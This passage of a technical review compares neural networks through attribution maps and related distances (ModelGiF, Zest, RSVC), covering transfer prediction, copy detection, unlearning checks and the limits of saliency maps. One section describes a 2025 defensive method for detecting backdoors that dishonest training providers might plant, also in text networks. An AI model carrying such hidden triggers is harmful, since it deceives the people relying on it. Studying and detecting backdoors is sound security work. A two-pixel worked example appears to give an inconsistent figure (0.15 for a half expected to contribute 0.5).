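At the end of the path, multiplying g(1) by x₁ − x₀ pixel by pixel gives exactly the integrated gradients map. Earlier points correspond to integrated gradients for darker versions of the image. By completeness,

Σᵢ (x₁ᵢ − x₀ᵢ) × gᵢ(t) = M(x₀ + t(x₁ − x₀)) − M(x₀)

so the accumulated gradient at each point accounts for the change in output up to that point. The formula that Song, Xu and colleagues print has an additional factor of t, which is harmless only at t = 1.

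Comparing accumulated gradients along the path can reveal differences between networks whose integrated gradients maps are identical. In a two-pixel example, both pixels are 0 in the blank image and 1 in the reference image. Network A's gradient is (1, 0) on the first half of the path and (0, 1) on the second half. Network B's gradient takes these values in the opposite order. Both networks have accumulated (0.5, 0.5) by the end, so their integrated gradients maps are the same. But on the first half of the path their accumulated gradients are perpendicular, which contributes 0.5 to the distance. The second half contributes another 0.15, for a total of 0.65.

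A drawback of this sensitivity is that nearly blank images influence the distance most, because a gradient near the start of the path is part of every later sum, while one near the end enters only the last few. These images are unlike anything the networks processed in training. Two networks that treat real photographs in the same way could be far apart because they respond differently to very faint ones.

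ModelGiF also differs from Song and colleagues' 2019 method in which output it explains. When a network produces a vector, M is the norm (length) of that vector, whereas the 2019 method averaged the maps of the separate units. If two encoders are identical except that one unit has the opposite sign, their norms are the same, so the gradients of the norms match. The average of the units is different, and so are its gradient-times-input maps. The norm is therefore unaffected by this arbitrary difference between encoders, or by any rotation of their outputs.

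### Which distance predicts transfer best

Song, Xu and colleagues tested all these kinds of distance on 17 Taskonomy networks. For each method, they calculated the Spearman correlation between its similarity table and the table of measured transfer. They used 1,000 reference images for the ModelGiF results.

| Method | Rank correlation with measured transfer |
|---|---|
| Zest | 0.359 |
| Attribution maps, absolute gradient | 0.619 |
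| Attribution maps, LRP | 0.682 |
| Attribution maps, DeepLIFT | 0.685 |
| Activations, compared by RSA | 0.777 |
| ModelGiF, images altered to mislead a network | 0.830 |
| ModelGiF, ordinary images | 0.834 |
| ModelGiF, images with patches from other images | 0.835 |

Attribution maps did worse than activations with all three attribution methods. An analyst who has the activations and only wants to predict transfer would therefore do better to compare them using RSA, which is simple and well known, than to compute ordinary saliency maps. ModelGiF did better than both and matched RSA with as few as 16 reference images.

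The comparison comes from the paper that introduced ModelGiF, which has the same first author as the 2019 study. The researchers had good reason to tune their new method carefully, and less reason to find the best settings for Zest or RSA. Zest was also at a disadvantage because it is designed for classifiers. Most of the 17 networks produce images or geometric estimates, and the test used only their encoders, which have no classes. Zest's low score is therefore weak evidence of how well it compares two classifiers. The table has no separate row for DEPARA, so it doesn't show whether adding relations between inputs helps.

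The result for attribution maps seems to contradict the 2019 study, in which LRP and gradient times input predicted transfer as well as SVCCA or better. But that study compared the maps against a different activation-based measure, and it checked only whether the nearest networks were among the five best sources. The 2023 comparison covers the whole ranking, so a method that finds the best sources can still do poorly if it orders the rest badly.

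The numbers also depend on how the tasks divide into groups. ModelGiF's tree has one group of five networks for two-dimensional tasks, one of eight for three-dimensional tasks, and two pairs, for semantic tasks and room geometry. These groups contain 40 of the 136 possible pairs. Suppose transfer is always better within a group than between groups. A table that recorded only whether two networks belong to the same group would then reach a rank correlation of

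√(3 × (40/136) × (96/136)) = 0.79

This is slightly above the result for RSA. A score of 0.78 is therefore possible without any information about which network within a group is the best source, and ModelGiF's 0.835 is only a little higher. Correlations calculated within each group would show how much more information the distances contain.

Song, Xu and colleagues do not give a margin of error. Each of the 17 networks appears in 16 pairs, so a single unusual network could shift the result noticeably. Repeating the calculation 17 times, leaving out a different network each time, would be an easy way to check the gap between 0.777 and 0.835.

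They also compared ModelGiF with integrated gradients, which use only the end of the path. ModelGiF was better in most cases when both started from a blank image. This suggests that the intermediate points help, and that using the norm as the output does not fully explain ModelGiF's advantage over the 2019 method.

### Detecting copied networks

A company that suspects a competitor of copying its network often can't inspect the competitor's weights. The weights may also differ from the original's, because the competitor can retrain the copy or train a new network to imitate the original's outputs. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023), a survey, describes two older approaches, comparing weights and comparing outputs. Comparing weights requires access to them and doesn't work across architectures, while comparing outputs depends on finding excellent test inputs. Zest combines elements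 of both by fitting linear models to each network's outputs and comparing the weights of those linear models.

To set a threshold for deciding whether two networks are related, *Zest-Model-Distance*, the description accompanying the method's code, recommends training at least five pairs of independent networks with the same architectures and data as the two in question. Dividing the distance between the original two by the average distance within these pairs gives a ratio, and a value below 1 counts as evidence that the original two are related.

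This rule is too lenient because about half of all independent pairs are closer than average, and it would wrongly flag them. If independent pairs have an average distance of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a distance of 0.49 is unremarkable, while 0.30 would be strong evidence that the networks are related. Requiring the suspicious pair to be closer than every reference pair is safer. With five reference pairs, this test would still flag an unrelated network one time in six. It takes 19 pairs to reduce that risk to 5 per cent.

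Song, Xu and colleagues tested ModelGiF on copies of a network made by training it further, removing some of its weights, transferring it to other images, or imitating it. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen copy as more closely related to the original than a randomly chosen independent network. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ModelGiF scored 1.00 in every test.

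The tests were easy, though, and several competing methods also scored 1.00 on most of them. The clearest differences were for imitations with additional training to resist misleading inputs. On CIFAR-10, ModelGiF's AUC for these was 1.00, against 0.92 for the best competitor, which compares how a network's outputs for different images are related. On a larger set of photographs, one other method also scored 1.00. Song, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is not large or difficult enough for a thorough comparison. They also did not include Zest, so the two explanation-based methods still have not been compared on the problem Zest was designed for.

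An AUC of 1.00 means that all the copies in the test were closer than all the independent networks. It doesn't provide a threshold, and distances may have a different range for another architecture or dataset, so ModelGiF requires reference pairs too.

### Checking whether a network has forgotten its training data

People may ask a company to remove their data from a trained network. The reliable way is to train a new network without the data, but this takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed faster methods, called approximate unlearning, that adjust the existing network. A model distance might show whether the adjustment worked.

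Song, Xu and colleagues followed a test that Jia, Chen and colleagues had designed for Zest. They trained a reference network on all the data and chose 128 training images to remove. They then used those images as reference images to measure the reference network's distance from three other networks.

| Network compared with the reference | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the data from a different random start | 0.74 | 0.77 |
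| Trained from scratch without the 128 images | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Adjusted to forget the 128 images | 0.41 | 0.55 |

A distance of 1 corresponds to an average cosine of zero, so on the 128 images, the accumulated gradients of the network that had never processed them were unrelated to those of the reference. The network trained on all the data had an average cosine of about 0.25 with the reference, despite starting from different random weights. Training two networks on the same image apparently makes their explanations of it more similar.

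Song, Xu and colleagues conclude from the third row that approximate unlearning does not remove the data thoroughly, but the low distances do not establish this. The adjusted network started as a copy of the reference network, so the two would probably be close on any image, including images neither had processed. A control would measure the distance on other images as well. If the adjusted network were farther from the reference on the 128 removed images than on the images it was supposed to remember, the adjustment would have had an effect specific to the removed images.

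The first two rows are more informative because both networks started from scratch. But Song, Xu and colleagues trained only one network of each kind per dataset, and distances between training runs vary with the seed. Several runs with and without the 128 images would show whether the gap between 0.74 and 1.00 is larger than this variation.

### Detecting tampered training

Customers who rent computers to train a network have to trust that the provider follows their instructions. A dishonest provider could add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) uses Zest to check for backdoors. The customer has several providers run the same short stretch of training from the same starting weights, then compares the networks they return.

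In the main test, eight honest servers and eight dishonest ones with different backdoors each trained a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 for 2,000 steps. The 16 networks form 120 pairs, 28 of which contain only honest networks. Honest networks should differ only by chance, so the distances between them should be nearly equal. The method sorts the 120 distances and finds the 28 consecutive ones with the smallest variance. A server passes if seven of its distances to the other servers could plausibly come from the same distribution.

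The method identified 99.6 per cent of the dishonest servers when the stretch came from the middle of training, but its accuracy was only 74.0 per cent when the stretch came from the very beginning, with random weights. Early in training, the order of the examples and other random choices can make honest networks diverge, and the distances between them vary much more. Later, the networks are already close to a solution and honest training changes them in similar ways. How well the distance detects dishonest servers therefore depends on how much honest copies differ.

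This study shares its first author with the original Zest paper, so it is not an independent test. In the study, the method also found the group of honest servers when it used the cosine distance between outputs, CKA of the final layer's activations or the distance between weights. The high accuracy is therefore not evidence that explanations contain information missing from outputs or activations.

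Jia, Wyllie and colleagues preferred Zest because it needed less data than comparing outputs, took less computation than CKA, and was harder to manipulate than comparing weights. They also report that it detected backdoors in networks that process text.

### Finding where two networks differ

All these systems reduce the difference between two networks to one number. In *Do Different Deep Metric Learning Losses Lead to Similar Learned Features?* (2021), Kobs and colleagues examined such differences in more detail by comparing 14 networks with the same architecture but different training losses, the quantities that training is meant to minimise. The networks had learned to place pictures of similar objects close together, which earlier work had found they did about equally well.

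Kobs and colleagues first correlated the networks' saliency maps of the same images. They then rendered realistic images of cars, changing one property at a time, such as colour or lighting, to see how each affected the networks. This second step can reveal differences, such as sensitivity to colour, that saliency maps alone would miss. Classification losses led to different features from losses based on ranking images by similarity.

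*IMACS* (Schoop and colleagues, 2022) summarises differences between two networks over a whole dataset. It cuts out the image regions with high attribution scores, groups those that look alike, and compares how much importance each network gives to each group. Schoop and colleagues applied it to two classifiers of satellite images to show how they differed on images from a new setting. A result such as "the second network gives more importance to this kind of field" is easier to act on than a distance of 0.4. However, the summary depends on how the regions are grouped, and it can only include regions to which the attribution method gave high scores.

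Averages can also hide differences between images. In a more recent comparison, Bok and colleagues found that the rank correlation between the maps for standard CLIP and its retrained versions ranged from high for some photographs to negative for others. The most important pixels overlapped little, even when the comparison included the top 20 per cent. The networks all had the same architecture, and the retrained versions had started from standard CLIP, so differences in architecture or random initialisation do not explain the disagreement.

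In some examples, the maps for standard CLIP seemed to highlight the background more. Bok and colleagues looked for this pattern across the dataset but found no clear statistical evidence for it, partly because many photographs contain several objects and have no obvious background. Computing the maps for 982 images and one person's brain scans took four to five days on a single GPU, which makes this kind of map impractical for comparing dozens of networks.

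## Whether networks with similar maps work alike

A distance between saliency maps can help to choose a network or detect a copy even if nobody knows why the maps are similar. Analysts often also want to conclude that two networks use the same information in the same way. That inference can fail in both directions, because two networks can have identical maps and still behave differently on the next image, or make identical predictions despite having different maps.

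### Different maps, same predictions

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, constructed two networks that always make the same predictions but can have very different maps. One network receives an image x and the other receives x + m, where m is the same for every image. A first-layer neuron in the original network computes w·x + b. The other network has the same weights, but its bias is b − w·m, so the neuron computes

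w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

The shift cancels out in the first layer, and everything after that layer is identical.

For example, a single neuron with weights (3, 1, −1, −2) could receive an image with two white and two black pixels. One version of the network encodes black as 0 and white as 1, and the other encodes black as −1 and white as 0.

| | Black = 0, white = 1 | Black = −1, white = 0 |
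|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −1, −1) |
| Bias | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient | (3, 1, −1, −2) | (3, 1, −1, −2) |
| Gradient times input | (3, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 2) |
| Integrated gradients from a black image | (3, 1, 0, 0) | (3, 1, 0, 0) |

The two gradient-times-input maps correlate at −0.74. One assigns all the attribution to the white pixels and the other to the black pixels.

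Kindermans and colleagues tested these two encodings with a handwritten-digit network that was 98.3 per cent accurate. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both encodings, but gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros did not. Adding SmoothGrad to a method did not change whether its maps were identical. Integrated gradients did give identical maps when the baseline was a black image, because the value of black differs between the encodings by the same shift as the input, so the shift cancels out.

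They then used a checkerboard pattern as the shift. Integrated gradients failed with every baseline they tried, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps. PatternAttribution, which works out its reference point from how the data vary, still gave the same map for both networks. They also chose a shift to make the gradient-times-input map of one digit resemble a drawing of a cat.

Kindermans and colleagues conclude that methods affected by such shifts are unreliable. A baseline of zeros is a black image in one encoding and a white image in the other, so the two maps compare the photograph with different images. An analyst comparing networks can prevent this by treating the conversion from photograph to input as part of each network, and computing every map with respect to the original photograph and the same baseline image. The two networks are then the same function of the same input, so any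 implementation-invariant method gives them identical maps. This step is important for downloaded networks, which often expect differently scaled pixels.

Comparing logit maps does not help when two networks have the same class probabilities but different logits, which happens when one network's logits equal the other's plus the same term for every class. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* points out that this term can be any function of the image without changing the training loss, so the logit maps can show almost any pattern.

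*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by altering a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet. The altered network's logit heatmaps highlighted the upper left corner of every image, while its probability heatmaps did not change from the original network's. Anyone who correlated the two networks' logit maps would wrongly conclude that they use different regions of a photograph to classify it.

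Nobody alters ordinary networks in this way, and their logit gradients usually have a sensible structure. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* suggests that this is because a classifier's logits implicitly model what the images in each class look like. Training that improved this implicit model made the gradient maps clearer, and training that made it worse had the opposite effect. Improving the implicit model lowered a ResNet18's accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-100 from 78.0 to 72.2 per cent. Two networks could therefore have similar logit maps because they model the images in a class similarly, even if they distinguish that class from others in different ways.

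Equally accurate networks can also have different maps because they depend on different features. If horses in the training data always have both a mane and a tail, one network may depend more on the mane and another more on the tail. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that in such cases no ranking of features can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts the mane first for one network and the tail first for the other, so it isn't stable. The difference between their maps is then correct, and hiding the tail in a photograph would make their outputs differ too.

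For methods that remove parts of the input, a large difference between two networks' maps guarantees a difference in their behaviour. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) proves that the size of a change in the model limits how much these maps can change. For SHAP, suppose two networks' outputs never differ by more than ε on any masked version of an image. Each SHAP score is an average of differences between the output with a region and the output without it, so the two networks' scores can differ by at most 2ε. If the scores for some region differ by 0.3, the outputs must differ by at least 0.15 on some masked version of the image. This limit doesn't apply to the correlation between maps. For example, the maps (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) correlate at −1, although the networks may behave almost identically.

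### Similar maps, different functions

Suppose two networks recognise zebras by their stripes and their horse-like outline. Network A outputs 1 only if both features are present, and network B outputs 1 if at least one is. For a photograph of a zebra, with a baseline that has neither feature, SHAP adds the features in both orders. In A, the feature added last gets all the credit, and in B, the feature added first does. SHAP then averages the credit over the two orders, so each feature scores ½ in both networks. The maps are identical, but for a striped sofa, A would output 0 and B would output 1.

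Two networks could also both have high scores across the zebra's body, especially in coarse Grad-CAM maps, even if one depended only on the stripes and the other only on the outline. A finer map might show higher scores along the edge of the body for the network that uses the outline, but the stripes also have edges, so the map would still be hard to interpret. Testing both networks on an image with the stripes removed and the outline intact would distinguish them much more clearly.

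Two networks can give large scores to the same region without that region being evidence for the class. *Explainable AI needs formalization* explains that gradients, LRP, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP can give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. Suppose an object's brightness depends on its class and on the lighting, while the brightness of the wall behind it depends only on the lighting. A network can subtract the wall's brightness from the object's to remove the effect of the lighting. The wall then gets a large negative score, although it contains no information about the class. Another network might give the wall a similar score because dark walls were common in its training photographs of that class.

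A larger and more varied probe set makes such mistakes less likely. In the zebra example, adding the striped sofa would reveal the difference, because both features would score 0 in A while the stripes would score 1 in B. Integrated gradients and SHAP scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, so if two networks had the same baseline and identical maps for every possible input, their outputs could differ only by a constant. Correlation weakens this guarantee because it ignores the size of the scores, so the analyst should also compare their totals.

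### What the impossibility results rule out

Two networks with identical maps can still respond differently to the same change in input. Suppose each network has a single input, whose value is 1, and the baseline is 0. As the input increases from 0 to 1, the first network's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while the second's rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. Integrated gradients and SHAP give the input a score of 1 in both networks, because both outputs increase by 1 overall. But a small further increase in the input would raise the first network's output and lower the second's.

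*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for moderately rich model classes, including neural networks, complete and linear methods such as integrated gradients and SHAP can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of its scores for each function.

The example extends to images with many pixels because integrated gradients is linear. A function that depends on only one pixel, and is zero at the baseline and at the pixel's actual value but not in between, has an integrated gradients map of zero everywhere. Adding it to a network therefore leaves the network's map unchanged. If the function is steep enough at the actual value, the original and altered networks respond in opposite ways to a slight brightening of that pixel, even though their maps correlate at 1.

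The theorem does not cover plain gradients, which are not complete. A gradient correctly gives the response to a very small change but guarantees nothing about larger ones. The theorem shows only that such functions can exist, and ordinary training might rarely produce them. However, the experiments in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* also gave results close to random guessing. The paper recommends defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly. For instance, an analyst can test whether brightening a region changes the prediction by brightening it and recording the output.

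Later papers identify conditions under which explanations are informative. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if the set of functions that match both a model's prediction for one input and its explanation is less able to fit random labels than the set that match the prediction alone. Gradients are not informative about differentiable functions in general, because the slope at one point places almost no limit on the function elsewhere. They become informative if the function is known to have small gradients and little curvature. SHAP is informative about shallow decision trees, but not about decision trees in general.

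Suppose two networks have the same output and gradient for an image, and neither gradient can change by more than L per unit of distance. At a distance d from the image, their outputs can differ by at most L × d². If L is 0.1, this limit is 0.1 at a distance of 1 and 0.9 at a distance of 3. Matching gradients are therefore good evidence that two smooth networks behave alike near an image, but much weaker evidence for networks with high curvature, whose gradients change rapidly. Günther and colleagues also show that an explanation can become informative if it holds for a whole neighbourhood of the input. Their proofs are about tabular data, and they leave the consequences for image classification to future work.

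Even if a feature's SHAP scores are zero in two networks, the networks may not both ignore it. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives a counterexample in which all the data lie on a ring in a plane. The function clearly depends on the horizontal position, yet the SHAP value of that position is zero everywhere on the ring. SHAP combines feature values from different data points, which can produce points off the ring, and the function's values there cancel out its dependence on the feature.

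Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table separately before computing the SHAP values. This covers the additional combinations, so a small average SHAP value then justifies discarding the feature. The method is practical for tables, but shuffling each pixel separately across photographs would produce images that look like noise. The result would apply to the network's behaviour on all those images, and most analysts don't want a result that broad.

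### Comparing the maps of networks and people

Proofs that maps can mislead do not show how often they do, so experiments are needed as well. Langlois, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity*, tested whether the regions with high scores in networks' saliency maps also matter to people. They used 25 images and six human measures. Three came from new experiments:

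- Recognisability: an average of nine people per image rated how recognisable small circular patches were on a six-point scale.
- Change sensitivity: about 63 people per image judged whether a red dot had moved between two presentations of the image.
- Spatial memory: about 90 people per image reproduced the position of a dot from memory. Each person's answer became the next person's starting point, in chains of 20 steps, so the dots gradually drifted towards landmarks in the image.

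The other three came from existing recordings of people's eye movements as they viewed images freely, searched for an object or searched for conspicuous regions. Correlations between the six kinds of human map ranged from 0.14 to 0.86. Langlois and colleagues also combined the six kinds into one map per image that captures as much of their shared variation as possible.

Langlois and colleagues compared the human maps with saliency maps from AlexNet, VGG, ResNet, EfficientNet and vision transformer networks. They made the saliency maps with three versions of guided backpropagation and three methods related to Grad-CAM. They also included networks with built-in attention modules, which learn during training to weight parts of the image. Some saliency maps were much smoother than others, so they blurred each kind by the amount that gave the highest average correlation with the human maps.

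The highest correlation with the combined human map was 0.71, for AlexNet with SmoothGrad applied to guided backpropagation. Correlations averaged 0.51 for the guided backpropagation methods, 0.38 for built-in attention and 0.27 for the Grad-CAM family. Choosing the blur to maximise the correlation could have inflated these results. But in a separate check with the blur fitted on half the images, the best correlation was 0.73 on those images and 0.72 on the rest.

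Langlois and colleagues then analysed why some network maps matched the human maps better than others. The attribution method explained 35.9 per cent of the variance in the average correlations, the architecture 25.3 per cent and the training set 1.5 per cent. These results are a further reason to use a single attribution method when comparing networks. The study included only three training sets, all of ordinary photographs, so the choice of training data could matter more in other comparisons.

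The correlation of 0.71 shows that saliency maps contain information about which regions matter to people, but it doesn't show that this information comes from what the networks learned. Guided backpropagation maps hardly change when a network's weights are random, and Langlois and colleagues report that their maps predicted human behaviour about as well as older models designed to find conspicuous regions without deep learning. Much of the match could therefore come from the photographs. The blurring may also have favoured guided backpropagation, because blurring can make a detailed map as smooth as a human one but can't sharpen a coarse Grad-CAM map. Maps from untrained copies of the same networks would show how much of the correlation depends on training.

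### Masking experiments on people and networks

Langlois and colleagues ran two experiments with altered images to test whether people or networks use the regions where the maps match, which a correlation can't show. In the first, 3,600 people viewed masked images for 200 milliseconds and chose the words that best described them. Each image was a greyscale photograph multiplied by one of AlexNet's saliency maps, which darkened regions with low scores. Some images used the photograph's own map, and others used a map computed from a different photograph for comparison.

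For all three attribution methods, people recognised images better with the correct mask than with one from a different photograph. Among the correct masks, people did best with those from guided backpropagation, which had also matched the human maps best. Its advantage over the other two methods was larger with correct masks than with masks from different photographs, so the advantage does not come only from guided backpropagation masks being easier to see through.

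The second experiment reversed the roles and masked the networks' input with the human maps. For each network, Langlois and colleagues took its top class for the original photograph and found the rank r of this class after masking. Their score was

N / (r + N)

where N is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the score is 0.999 if the class is still at the top, 0.91 if it falls to rank 100 and 0.50 if it comes last. The correct masks gave higher average scores than masks from other photographs for every kind of human map. The human maps that correlated most with the networks' maps also tended to give the highest scores.

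These experiments are good evidence that the highlighted regions contain information that both people and networks can use, but weaker evidence that they use it in the same way. A mask that leaves a dog's head visible helps both, whether they recognise the dog by shape or by fur. A mask from an untrained network or an edge detector might also help if it kept the dog's outline visible.

Other research suggests that the usefulness of saliency maps depends on the task. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that attribution maps helped people on two datasets but not on a third, ImageNet. A method's usefulness was strongly related to how similar the highlighted features of the two classes looked. The methods that helped least on the first two datasets were among the best by a standard measure of faithfulness, so a good faithfulness score doesn't guarantee that a map will be useful.

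### Testing two networks without relying on their maps

An analyst can adapt the masking experiment to test whether networks A and B, where their maps differ, also use different parts of the image. For each photograph, the analyst selects one region that scores high only in A's map and another of the same size that scores high only in B's, hides each in turn, and records how much each network's probability for the true class falls. The results might be as follows.

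| Hidden region | Fall in A's probability | Fall in B's probability |
|---|---|---|
| High scores only in A's map | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| High scores only in B's map | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Random region of the same size | 0.08 | 0.09 |

A is affected more by losing its own region than by losing B's, by 0.20, and the same difference for B is 0.13. The sum of these differences, 0.33, measures how well the maps predict which network depends on which region. It would be about zero if the maps were unrelated to the networks' behaviour. It would not change if one network were generally more sensitive to masking or one region generally more informative.

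The analyst should repeat the test with different fillings, such as grey, blur or a patch from another photograph, because a grey square can itself affect a network. Probabilities or accuracy are more suitable measures than logits. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* points out that a fall in a logit measures how typical the masked image is under the network's implicit model of the class, not how well the network distinguishes that class from others. If the saliency maps came from masking, the test is less convincing because it partly repeats the original calculation.

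Agreement on errors requires no masking at all. Suppose two networks each classify 80 per cent of photographs correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64 per cent and both wrong on 4 per cent, so they would agree in this sense on 68 per cent. If they actually agree on 85 per cent, the agreement corrected for chance is

(0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53

where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A stricter version counts how often both give the same wrong answer. Even this can come from the photographs, because a blurred or mislabelled image may mislead most networks. The result should therefore be compared with the agreement between other pairs of networks on the same images.

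Responses to altered images show more about which features the networks use. For a photograph of a zebra, the analyst might remove the stripes, distort the outline, remove the colour and replace the background. Suppose these changes lower one network's probability by 0.6, 0.1, 0 and 0.2, and the other's by 0.1, 0.5, 0 and 0.2. The two sets of responses correlate at −0.18, so the networks depend on different features, even if both saliency maps have high scores all over the zebra. Kobs and colleagues used rendered cars for the same purpose. This test can reveal only the differences that the analyst thought to look for.

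### Finding the concepts that two networks do not share

RSVC, a method by Kondapaneni and colleagues, searches for such differences without a prepared list of alterations. It compares two networks on one class, such as blue jays, by looking for visual concepts, which are groups of image patches that produce similar activations in a network.

1. Collect the photographs that either network assigns to the class, and cut them into patches.
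2. Put one network's activations for all the patches in a table A₁ and approximate it as A₁ ≈ U₁W₁. Each row of W₁ is a concept, and each column of U₁ records how strongly one concept is present in every patch.
3. Predict each column of U₁ from the other network's activations with a linear model that favours using few neurons.
4. Correlate the predictions with the actual values. A high correlation means that the other network also represents the concept.
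5. Repeat the process with the networks in opposite roles.

In one illustration, both networks have a concept for the sky behind the bird, but only one represents the blue jay's tail well. This comparison is more specific than a distance or a heatmap. A saliency map might show that one network has higher scores on the tail, but it wouldn't show whether the other network could recognise a tail at all.

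Pictures of the patches where a concept is strongest can be misleading, because two networks may share their top few patches and still differ on all the others. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore also show the patches for which the prediction was much too high or low. If the prediction is too high for patches of blue sky, for instance, the other network may not distinguish the blue of the tail from the blue of the sky.

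Another test checks whether a concept missing from the other network affects the original network's decisions. It replaces one column of U₁ with values predicted from the other network, reconstructs the activations and runs the rest of the original network. If the decisions change, they depend on the part of the concept that the other network lacks. As a control, the test repeats the replacement with values predicted from the original network's own activations, because even those predictions are imperfect.

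Kondapaneni and colleagues compared convolutional networks, transformers and networks trained without labels, and found that concepts unique to one model could explain some of the differences between models. A high correlation means that the other network's activations contain the information, but that network may not use it in its decisions. The replacement test can't show whether it does, because the test measures the effect on the network that the concept came from. To claim that both networks use the tail, an analyst should hide it in the photographs and check that both networks' outputs change.
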